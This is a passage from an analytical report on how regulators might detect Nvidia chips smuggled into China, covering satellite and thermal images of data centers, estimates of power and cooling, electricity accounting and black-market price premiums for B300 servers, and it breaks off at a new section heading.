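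The training runs that outsiders can see also account for few of the chips. Unemployment Labs' best estimates for five of the six models add up to about 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwells. At 2.5 H100e each, that is at most about 23,000 H100e, less than a tenth of the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling through 2025. Some or all of those Blackwells may also have been rented lawfully. Including the labs' experiments would raise the total, perhaps several times over, but they leave no public trace. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which would be about 750,000 chips at an assumed 2 kilowatts each.

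A company may also have restricted chips and still release models that show no sign of them. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could assess from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun and Zhipu all matched Hopper, which fits lawful H800s and smuggled H100s equally well. A developer that bought smuggled Blackwells this autumn might not release anything trained on them until well into 2027. In DeepSeek's case, The Information reported the smuggling in December 2025, the model came out in April 2026, and the first public technical evidence of Blackwells followed in November.

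## What do power draw, heat and construction reveal about a data center's chips?

From satellite photographs and electricity records, an analyst can tell that a large computing site is at a particular address and roughly how much power it uses, but not what type of chip is inside or how the owner got it. The parameters of a released model can show which type of chip its developer used, though they don't reveal where the chip was.

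Analysts use power draw, heat and construction to search for undeclared data centers and to estimate how much computing power a known data center contains. The search fails for small sites, and the estimate depends on which type of chip analysts assume the data center uses.

### Signs of a data center

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the chillers that do this at a large AI site are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two other signs: rows of backup generators, usually diesel, beside the building, and a substation that connects it to the grid.

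Any of these features can appear at a factory, so analysts look for the combination. A warehouse can be as large and flat-roofed as a data center, but it has trucks and loading areas along its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Some data centers also lack the usual visible features. Chinese substations are often indoors, and Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data center can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

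Electricity records can also help identify a data center, because it draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much more by day than by night. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, called infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers and proposed using energy consumption to work out how much computing a site could do. Later studies have been more cautious about this kind of evidence, mainly because of small sites.

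### How the signs fade with size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data center could be before each detection method stops working. The paper studies possible international agreements on AI, but a regulator looking for smuggled chips has the same problem.

| Computing capacity | Power | Visible cooling | Who else has a similar power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
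| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, plus millions of other commercial customers in the United States alone |

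A 10 MW data center has unusually large cooling equipment for its size. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and cooling towers are much more common on bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. There are several million of those smaller buildings, so many of them have towers, but most are modest rooftop units rather than tall arrays on the ground. A site with 100 H100e, by contrast, fits inside a 12-metre container and uses a kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

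Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 MW are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Their main evidence is a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to classify whether a satellite image shows a data center. It found every sampled data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

This is weak evidence for a threshold at exactly 10 MW. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The largest missed site had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the sample does not show whether sites between 3.2 and 10 MW would be found. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

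They also don't say how many larger sites Clymer tested or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. This false positive rate matters a great deal in a search. Suppose a province has 50,000 large buildings, including 20 undeclared data centers above 10 MW. A program that finds all 20 but also flags 1% of the other buildings would produce about 520 suspects, only 4% of them undeclared data centers. Analysts could check 520 buildings by hand, but at a false positive rate of 10% they would have about 5,000 to check.

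The threshold is also a limit on power rather than computing capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 10 MW is enough for about 7,700 H100s. The same power would run 5,000 Blackwells at 2 kilowatts each, which equal about 12,500 H100e. The paper cites an estimate that chip performance per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 each year. If that continues, a building that stays just below 10 MW could hold about four times as much computing capacity after three years.

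### Look-alikes

Even when a site is large enough to stand out, it may not be an AI data center. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the power used by data centers went to work other than AI. A 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70% confidence that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. They thought this range was probably too low, partly because they were missing Chinese facilities, and the AI building boom since then has presumably raised the number.

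Cryptocurrency mines are especially easy to confuse with AI sites, because they too are racks of chips running day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. Heat doesn't distinguish the two either. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, an article about a company that sells thermal satellite images, gives the example of a bright hot spot in Rockdale, Texas, which is a cryptocurrency mine.

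Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity records, which they treat as independent. A data center that looks like an ordinary building may still have an unusual power draw. But a cryptocurrency mine or a large cold store also has heavy cooling and a constant load, so adding electricity records to the images does little to distinguish it from a data center.

Anyone can photograph a site from orbit without permission, but electricity records belong to a utility. A regulator in Malaysia could ask the local grid company for them, but an American regulator could not get records for a site in China this way, which is why Wasil and colleagues mention espionage as one way to get grid data.

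### Searching in practice

Analysts may miss a site they could recognise in a satellite image because nobody has looked at the right image. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, one set of images covering all of China would cost more than $140 million. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new roofs, but each pixel is ten metres wide, which is far too coarse to count cooling fans. Governments with their own satellites are less constrained.

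Public researchers usually start with a tip. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, read that some were in Madison County, and searched free images of the county for freshly cleared land. It then confirmed the site by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. A secret site would produce fewer such tips.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is impressive for a small organisation using mostly public sources, but about half of the world's capacity was still missing. The database favours large and recent sites, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Most owners of the missing data centers were probably not hiding anything, so a data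 center's absence from the database is no reason to suspect its owner.

Deliberate concealment makes the search harder at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they can't confidently rule out hidden sites of that size or of 10,000 H100e. They call this part of their analysis highly uncertain because intelligence agencies may have abilities that aren't publicly known, and many chips have no publicly traced owner.

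Evaders may not need large sites. The new American rule on remote access applies from about 760 H100s, which draw only about 1 MW. The 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells that Unemployment Labs estimated for Kimi K3, which may have been rented lawfully, would draw 4 to 6 MW. A developer can also split a training run between buildings. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, where each site draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They expect this to become practical for governments even if it raises costs by 30%, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for data centers.

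Hiding a large national stock in small sites would be harder. If the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate ended up in China were all in sites below 10 MW, there would have to be more than 150 sites, each with builders, suppliers and staff who might talk. Smuggled chips are more likely to be in ordinary, known data centers, where satellite images show the building but can't distinguish the forbidden servers from the others.

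An inspector inside the building could find them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) recommends satellite and infrared images, especially combined with inspections of suspect sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to plan nuclear inspections, as Wasil and colleagues note. But the agency has agreements that let its inspectors in, and the United States has no such right in China.

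### From cooling fans to chips

Once analysts know where a data center is, they can estimate its size from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity is closely related to visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans. After identifying the type of equipment and counting the units, it calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

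IT power is the power that goes to the computers. The overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting also produce. To get the whole facility's power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others.

The calculation can be very accurate. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit stated how much water the towers could circulate, which is equivalent to about 212 MW under the standard conversion.

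Other sites are harder to estimate. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the model's prediction. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI used some of those figures to adjust the model, so they are a weaker test than new sites would be. It thinks an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

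That accuracy depends on identifying the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Such an error is easy to catch when the result is absurd, but a smaller one might go unnoticed.

Using several sources can improve an estimate of a data center's power. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some came from direct reports, and others from cooling equipment or chip numbers. American companies often have to file air-quality permits for their generators, which provide another check. Foreign sites may have no public permits, so there will often be fewer sources for the places where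 smuggled chips are likely to be.

The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × overheads)

These overheads cover the rest of the server and the other equipment in the computer room. The formula also requires the chip type, which satellite images can't show. If Epoch AI has no direct information about the type, it relies on which chips the owner is thought to have bought and assumes they went into service about three months after sale.

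This is a sensible way to estimate the world's computing capacity, but it cannot uncover smuggling. The estimate starts from the chips the owner is believed to have, so it leaves out any obtained secretly. If a Chinese company filled a hall with smuggled Blackwells but was known to have bought only domestic chips, an analyst using this method would conclude that the hall was full of domestic chips.

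### Colossus

Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good test because so much about it is public. According to the Federation of American Scientists, estimates based on its cooling equipment range from about 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity is 300 MW.

The published figure lies within the cooling estimate's range of 200 to 500 MW, but that range is too wide to narrow down the number of chips much. With Epoch AI's overheads, each H100 needs about 2.1 kilowatts of total facility power, so 200 MW would support about 96,000 H100s and 500 MW about 240,000. Epoch AI puts Colossus at 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. An analyst with only the cooling estimate could not have told which of these counts was right, so an owner who had declared 100,000 chips and installed 200,000 would have passed the test.

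The substations allowed a more precise estimate. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image of the site that labeled a planned substation as 150 MW. A third substation of about the same size appeared later, so an observer could infer that it would also supply about 150 MW. This was consistent with the utility's statement in May 2025 that xAI was expecting another 150 MW that autumn. The inference relied on the published capacity of a similar substation next door, and a regulator will rarely have such a comparison at a foreign site.

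### Horinger and the missing chip type

The Chinese company Huawei runs a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity in August 2026 at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents.

Land clearing began in October 2023. In June 2025, Epoch AI saw coloured streaks on some of the first building's cooling fans and judged that the building was running. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan looks smeared. Photographs from March 2026 showed condensed water vapour above the first building and a crane still standing over the second. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building was running by August. Estimated computing capacity rose from 19,000 to 41,000 and then 81,000 H100e.

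The images therefore give good evidence of when the buildings started operating. The figure of 81,000 H100e is much less certain, because it assumes that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and the images would look the same if it used Nvidia chips. The same 170 MW could run about 130,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, or about 115,000 after allowing for the other equipment in the computer room. It could also run 85,000 Blackwells at 2 kilowatts each, equal to more than 210,000 H100e.

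The assumption is reasonable at Horinger because Huawei designs its own AI chips and wants customers to see that they work, and a local report says that a building still under construction will hold a newer Ascend model. A DeepSeek site would be harder to judge, since the company has used both Huawei and Nvidia hardware. Even a site with mostly legal chips could contain some smuggled ones. Three thousand Blackwells would need about 6 MW, which is less than 4% of Horinger's power and far less than the error in the estimate.

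The same amount of power can support very different amounts of computing capacity, depending on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e, based on Google's own chips. That is about 840 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 480 at Horinger. By late 2028, Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt, almost five times the Horinger figure.

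Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even if Horinger were full of Blackwells, its share would be only about 18%. An estimate of a site's power can therefore put a useful upper limit on its computing capacity, even if it can't show which chips are there. A regulator could use satellite images to judge fairly confidently whether a Chinese developer has a million H100e in one place.

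### Gas turbines and the dispute over satellite images

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is difficult to tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can't show the chips, but they can independently confirm construction and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity.

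Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power from outside, at least for large sites with visible cooling. But their pessimism about identifying the type of chip was justified, and export rules depend on the type. For example, Huawei can install any number of its Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia without breaking an American limit on where Nvidia chips can go.

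The federation's best example of a violation seen from above involves the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site. In 2024, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but by April 2025, aerial photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 at the site. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

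A turbine is large, stands outdoors and has a distinctive exhaust stack. More importantly, the permit limited the number of turbines at a named address, so anyone who could count them could compare the total with the limit. The main innocent explanation was that the authorities had issued further permits, which an investigator could check in the records. An investigator trying to prove chip diversion from a photograph would need to see inside the building, recognise a restricted model and show that its owner had no right to it. A photograph of 35 cooling towers can't show a similar violation, because no chip rule limits the number of cooling towers.

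The same comparison suggests a way to make chip rules easier to check from outside. If a licence limited a site's total power, or required the owner to declare its cooling equipment, a satellite could detect some violations directly. But the rule would restrict power rather than chips, so an owner could stay within it by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

### Estimating hidden activity from electricity

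Metering a data center's electricity gives a more precise estimate of its chips than counting its fans. Scher and Thiergart describe "power accounting," in which inspectors calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare it with the site's actual use. If a data center declares 10,000 H100s, its servers should need up to 13 MW. If they draw 16 MW, the extra 3 MW could power about 2,300 undeclared H100s.

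But the extra power could be running ordinary servers or older, less efficient chips, and Scher and Thiergart say that either mixture makes the method difficult. A chip whose built-in speed limit has been removed might draw extra power too. The method can also miss undeclared chips, because servers seldom all run at full power. If the declared chips average 80% of their maximum, they use 10.4 MW, and the owner could run another 2,000 H100s without exceeding the expected 13 MW.

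Economists have tried something similar for whole countries. In 1996, Daniel Kaufmann and Aleksander Kaliberda used electricity consumption to estimate how much business in former communist countries was missing from official statistics, known as the shadow economy. They reasoned that unofficial businesses use electricity too, so consumption should follow total economic activity. If official output falls much faster than electricity consumption, the difference suggests that activity has moved into the shadow economy.

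Suppose a country's economy has a size of 100, of which 90 is official and 10 is hidden. Official output then falls by 40%, to 54, while electricity consumption falls by only 20%. If total activity has also fallen by 20%, it is now 80, so the hidden part must be 26, about a third of the economy.

The main objection is that electricity consumption and economic activity may not move together. In a slump, people still heat and light buildings, and half-empty factories keep machines running. If electricity consumption falls only half as fast as activity, then total activity in the example has fallen by 40%, to 60. The hidden part is only 6, which is still a tenth of the economy, so the apparent boom in the shadow economy was an error. The method also misses hidden work that uses little electricity, such as childcare, and businesses that burn other fuels. More efficient equipment can make activity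 seem to shrink. The method also needs a separate estimate of the hidden share in the starting year.

These problems would be worse for anyone trying to estimate chip smuggling this way. China's average electricity demand is more than 1,000 gigawatts, so the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips estimated by Nanos and colleagues would be less than 0.15% of it. Looking only at data centers would help, but if they drew 20 gigawatts, an 8% error in estimating how much power the lawful hardware uses would be as large as the restricted chips' entire draw. The relationship between computing and electricity also changes much faster than the one between output and electricity, because chips improve every year.

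A more basic difference is that smuggled chips don't necessarily add to electricity consumption. A hidden workshop uses power on top of what the official economy uses, but a Chinese company that installs smuggled H100s instead of Ascends may use no more power, and could use less for the same amount of computing. Electricity use can show that a country has more computers than its statistics suggest, but not whether the chips in them are lawful.

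### Data centers that are missing or idle

Satellite images are better at showing that a buyer has nowhere to put its chips than at finding a secret site, because the investigator may already have an address. A licence application or sales contract may name the data center where the chips will go. If a satellite image shows an empty field there, the chips must be somewhere else.

The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates shows how far a company's announcements can differ from actual construction. Khazna, the developer, announced in October 2024 that the 100 MW site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. By then Khazna had moved the expected completion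 of the first phase to December 2026.

Nothing about this delay suggests that Khazna broke a chip rule. The federation notes that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to completion, so the original 15-month schedule was very ambitious. But if a supplier had relied on that schedule and delivered tens of thousands of chips in the autumn of 2025, the building would not have been ready for them. The chips could have been lawfully stored in a warehouse or on their way to another country. A regulator who compared the delivery dates with the images would know to ask where the chips were.

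A finished building may also stand idle, and thermal images could help detect this. SatVu, the company behind the Rockdale image, launched its HotSat-2 satellite in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. According to Payload, SatVu says such images can reveal when a data center turns on its air conditioning and when a substation starts to give off heat. SatVu sells these images, so it may overstate what they can show. The Federation of American Scientists thinks useful heat signatures would probably be visible at this resolution, but leaves the subject for future research.

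Repeated thermal images might expose a scheme like the one alleged in DeepSeek's case, in which servers were moved to China after an inspection. The cooling equipment would stay on the roof, so an ordinary photograph might show no change, but the building would give off less heat. The drop would be easier to notice at a small site. Removing 2,000 Blackwells takes away about 4 MW, which is most of the heat from a 5 MW data center but only 2% of the heat from a 200 MW one. The owner could also hide the drop by putting other servers in the empty racks, and a data center that has lost its customers would give off less heat too.

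## What does a high black-market price reveal about the amount of smuggling?

When traders in Shenzhen quote a price for a banned server, they also name the chip inside it, which satellite images cannot show. The price premium is the black-market price of a chip or server divided by its ordinary price where it is legal to sell. For a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, the premium rose from about 1.2 in late 2025 to at least 5 in November 2026.

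A jump in the black-market price might mean that smuggling is booming or that it has become much harder, and the price alone doesn't show which.

### The price record

Premiums in the known cases up to 2025 were modest. In one case that Epoch AI lists, 4,800 chips worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $230 million, or 1.3 times as much. In another, about 2,000 chips worth roughly $50 million sold for $103 million, about twice as much.

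The black-market prices in these two cases were similar, at about $48,000 and $52,000 per chip. In a third case, 2,400 chips sold for $120 million, or $50,000 each. The premiums in the first two cases differ mainly because the manufacturer's price works out to $37,500 per chip in one and $25,000 in the other. An analyst therefore needs a reliable lawful price to calculate a reliable premium.

The best price record for 2026 is for B300 servers. A Reuters report by Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) covers late 2025 and April, and OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* summarises what traders told the *Financial Times* in June. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a price for early November. On 25 November the *Washington Post* reported Shenzhen sellers' asking prices from that time and from two months earlier. *Export-banned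 Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the highest quote.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $590,000 (4 million yuan) | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | $1.0 million (7 million yuan) | $550,000 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million (over 8 million yuan) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 2.0 to 2.8 |
| Late September 2026 | $2 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
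| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 4.7 to 5.6 |
| 25 November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5.0 to 6.8 |

The American price for September and early November is from the *Post* in late November. June has a range because the *Financial Times* put the usual American price at about $400,000, while Reuters' sources had said $550,000 two months earlier.

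These are mostly asking prices, and buyers may have paid less. The *Post* could not authenticate the servers in Shenzhen, so some sellers may not have had what they advertised. Downing's headline refers to a "rack", which may not be exactly the same product.

Rents offer a rough check on the quoted prices. In April, according to Pan and colleagues, companies that could no longer afford to buy a B300 server were renting one for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rent, before electricity, a 7 million yuan server pays for itself in about three years and a $3 million server in about nine. Unless rents have roughly tripled since April, the November prices make sense only for buyers who badly need their own hardware, and there may be few of them.

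### What a premium contains

Part of a premium pays for legal risk. Smugglers have to recover the cost of seized servers from the ones that arrive, so losing 10% of shipments raises the price they need by 11%. If seizures were the only extra cost, a premium of 2 would mean that smugglers lose half their shipments, and a premium of 5 that they lose four out of five. Such heavy losses are hard to believe, so other things must explain much of the recent premium. Smugglers also want to be paid for the risk of prison, which doesn't depend on how many servers get through.

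Middlemen's margins also raise the price. Epoch AI notes that all the known diversion cases went through middlemen. If three traders in a row each add 20%, the price rises by 73% even if nobody loses a shipment. Chinese technology companies may add another middleman, because many avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions.

The lack of a warranty, by contrast, should lower the black-market price. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so the premium understates how much buyers would pay for the same server with normal support.

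The rest comes from scarcity. When there are fewer servers than buyers want, sellers can charge what the most eager buyers will pay and keep the difference as profit, even if smuggling costs no more than before. In late 2025, a trader who bought a B300 server at the American price and sold it in China made less than $90,000 before expenses. By late November 2026, the same trade made at least $2.4 million. Profits like that attract new smugglers, so a high premium may lead to more smuggling some months later, even if a successful crackdown first caused it.

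### Why the same premium fits less smuggling or more

A simple invented market shows why the price doesn't reveal the quantity. Let P be the premium over the American price and Q the number of servers smuggled in each year, in thousands. For simplicity, assume supply and demand are straight lines. Buyers want fewer servers as the price rises, so let demand be P = 10 − Q. Smugglers need a higher price to bring in more servers, so let supply be P = Q/4. The market settles where the two are equal, at 10 − Q = Q/4, which gives Q = 8 and P = 2.

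| | Demand | Supply | Premium | Servers smuggled (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | P = 10 − Q | P = Q/4 | 2 | 8 |
| Tougher enforcement | P = 10 − Q | P = Q | 5 | 5 |
| Growing demand | P = 25 − Q | P = Q/4 | 5 | 20 |
| Some of both | P = 15 − Q | P = Q/2 | 5 | 10 |

A regulator who sees the premium rise from 2 to 5 can't tell whether smuggling has fallen by more than a third or risen by 150%. Knowing that enforcement has become tougher doesn't settle the question, because in the last row smuggling has grown by a quarter despite tougher enforcement. The regulator needs at least a rough idea of whether volumes are rising or falling, for example from the number of sellers and listings.

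A low premium is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that few people want smuggled chips or that smugglers can get plenty of them. Epoch AI's median estimates put smuggling at 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, yet at the end of 2025 a B300 server cost only about 1.2 times as much in China as in the United States. If the estimates are right, the premium was low while smuggling was at its highest known level.

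Banned chips can even be cheaper to rent in China. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* describes a *Financial Times* finding that Chinese data centers charged $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States. Smuggling may have contributed to the lower price, but China had also bought nearly 200,000 A100s before the ban, and their owners could rent them out without any smuggling.

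Rising prices also distort dollar estimates of smuggling. A billion dollars bought about 1,700 B300 servers at the Chinese price of late 2025, but only about 330 at $3 million each. If the value of the trade doubled over that year, the number of servers fell by more than half.

### What pushed prices up in 2026

Reuters' sources blamed the spring price rise on both supply and demand. US authorities prosecuted Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, in March, and prices rose sharply once the black market came under pressure. But prices had been climbing since early in the year, and demand was growing quickly. The Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen reported that their models handled up to six or seven times as many tokens in February and March as in December. Uncertainty over lawful exports of the H200 also pushed more buyers towards the B300.

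Comparing Chinese prices with American ones removes the effect of a worldwide shortage, which seems to have been small. American buyers paid about 10% more in April than in late 2025, while the Chinese price rose by 75%. But the comparison can't show whether the Chinese price rose because smuggling became harder or because demand in China grew. Both probably happened, as in the last row of the invented example, so the amount of smuggling could have risen or fallen. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Trade wars* similarly read the June prices as a sign that evasion had become harder and that demand had persisted.

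China's customs freeze could, by itself, either increase or reduce smuggling. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links the June prices partly to this freeze, which held up chips that Washington had approved. Companies that can't import approved chips may turn to smugglers, which raises both the premium and the amount of smuggling. But if customs officers also search more cargo, they will catch more smuggled servers, so the premium will rise while smuggling falls.

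The price of five-year-old A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 around the same time. This is poor evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies can sell their old A100s to each other without bringing new chips into the country. A more relevant price is that of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation chip that the United States bars from export to China. It rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000 yuan, although this too could reflect either lower supply or higher demand.

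More lawful supply should reduce demand for smuggled chips. Epoch AI notes that black-market demand appeared to fall in July 2025, when the US lifted its restrictions on the H20. It is unclear whether demand recovered after China blocked H20 purchases.

In November 2026, prices in China and elsewhere moved in different directions. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s, after the new rule on remote access. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had named the rule as its reason for selling. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Rental prices dipped as Asian data centers looked for American customers for their spare capacity.

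B300s were apparently becoming easier to get outside China while sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million or more. The rule could explain both if it cut Chinese companies off from rented chips and left them wanting their own servers. The difference between the price in China and the price elsewhere indicates how hard it is to get a server into China, but not how many servers get through. Smuggling could surge if smugglers bought the surplus B300s, or it could fall while the premium kept rising if American companies bought them.

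### Price changes around dated events

Price changes in the days around an event could be more informative than price levels, because fewer other things change in a few days. The best model for this approach is *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, in which DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2010) looked for signs of illegal sales in the share prices of arms manufacturers.

They studied eight countries under UN arms embargoes between 1990 and 2005, such as Angola, Liberia and Sudan, and chose 18 events that suddenly intensified or eased a conflict. A company that obeys an embargo gains nothing when the fighting gets worse, and may lose, because the embargo will probably last longer. A company that breaks the embargo can sell more weapons, so investors who know about its sales should bid up its shares.

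For 153 companies, the economists calculated the abnormal return over the three days around each event, meaning the change in share price beyond what the national stock market would predict. They couldn't observe which companies were breaking embargoes, so they compared companies based in more and less corrupt countries, on the theory that a company in a corrupt country risks less by breaking an embargo.

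An event that increased the fighting lowered share prices by an average of 0.42 percentage points in the less corrupt countries and raised them by 0.73 points in the more corrupt ones. When DellaVigna and La Ferrara repeated the comparison at 396 other points in time, up to 200 trading days before or after the events, they found a gap this large only once. The gap also disappeared for events outside embargo periods, which is evidence against innocent explanations. For example, a war might raise share prices because armies will later have to replace the weapons they use up, but that should happen with or without an embargo.

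The result is an average for a group of companies and doesn't show which ones broke the law. DellaVigna and La Ferrara found 19 companies whose shares repeatedly moved in the suspicious direction during the same conflict, but they consider this evidence useful only for deciding whom to investigate. To estimate profits from share prices, they also had to guess how much each event changed the demand for arms. They estimated that a typical company in a more corrupt country made $1.7 million a year from illegal sales to one embargoed country if demand changed by 40%, or $2.2 million if it changed by 20%.

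Share prices would probably work less well for detecting chip smuggling than for detecting illegal arms sales. The effects in the arms study were stronger for small companies, for which illegal sales are a larger part of the business. Nvidia is so big that changes in smuggling would hardly affect its share price, and front companies don't have publicly traded shares.

Black-market prices could be used in a similar way, and might even help estimate the amount of smuggling. Suppose that, in the invented market, police shut down a ring that supplied half of the smuggled servers. Supply changes from P = Q/4 to P = Q/2, and the premium rises by 67%, from 2 to 3.3. If the ring had supplied only a tenth of the servers, the premium would have risen by 9%. The size of the jump suggests the ring's share of the market. If the jump implies a share of half, and court documents show that the ring moved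 4,000 servers a year, smugglers were bringing in about 8,000 a year in total.

This calculation depends on how buyers respond to higher prices. If they give up more easily, with demand at P = 4 − Q/4, the starting point is still a premium of 2 and a quantity of 8. But the same 67% jump would mean that the ring had supplied 80% of the market, so an analyst would estimate a total of only 5,000 servers. Arrests may also scare off other smugglers, which would make the ring's share of the market look larger than it was.

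The date of the event also has to match the date when supply changed. Stock market investors can react to a coup within hours. But the US government had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company long before the March indictment, so some of the effect on prices may have come months earlier.

Analysts would need something to compare the price with as well. The American price of the same server would reveal worldwide shortages, and the price of Chinese-made AI chips might reveal changes in Chinese demand. But the second comparison is imperfect, because buyers who can't get a smuggled B300 will bid up the alternatives, as they did with A100s in June. (For chips with built-in limits, the price gap between locked and unlocked ones might be a better measure.)

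The biggest obstacle is that nobody publishes regular black-market prices, which makes it hard to separate a rule's effect from an existing trend. The asking price of a B300 server rose by 40%, from $2 million to $2.8 million, in the six weeks or so before 9 November. At that pace, it would have reached about $3.2 million by 25 November even without the rule that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November. The actual quotes were $3 million to $3.4 million, so the rule had no clear effect on the price in Shenzhen in its first nine days.

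Buyers may have seen tighter rules coming, since Downing had already reported that Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners. There are also only three prices, probably from different dealers, so a 10% effect could easily go unnoticed.

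## What do resale listings and purchase records reveal?

A jump in the black-market price could mean more smuggling or less, so a regulator needs some measure of quantity to tell which. Advertisements and purchase contracts are easy to find because sellers want customers and public bodies often publish their orders. Both are good evidence that banned chips are for sale in China, and contracts often name the buyer, but it is hard to estimate the number of chips from either.

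### What searches of the open market found

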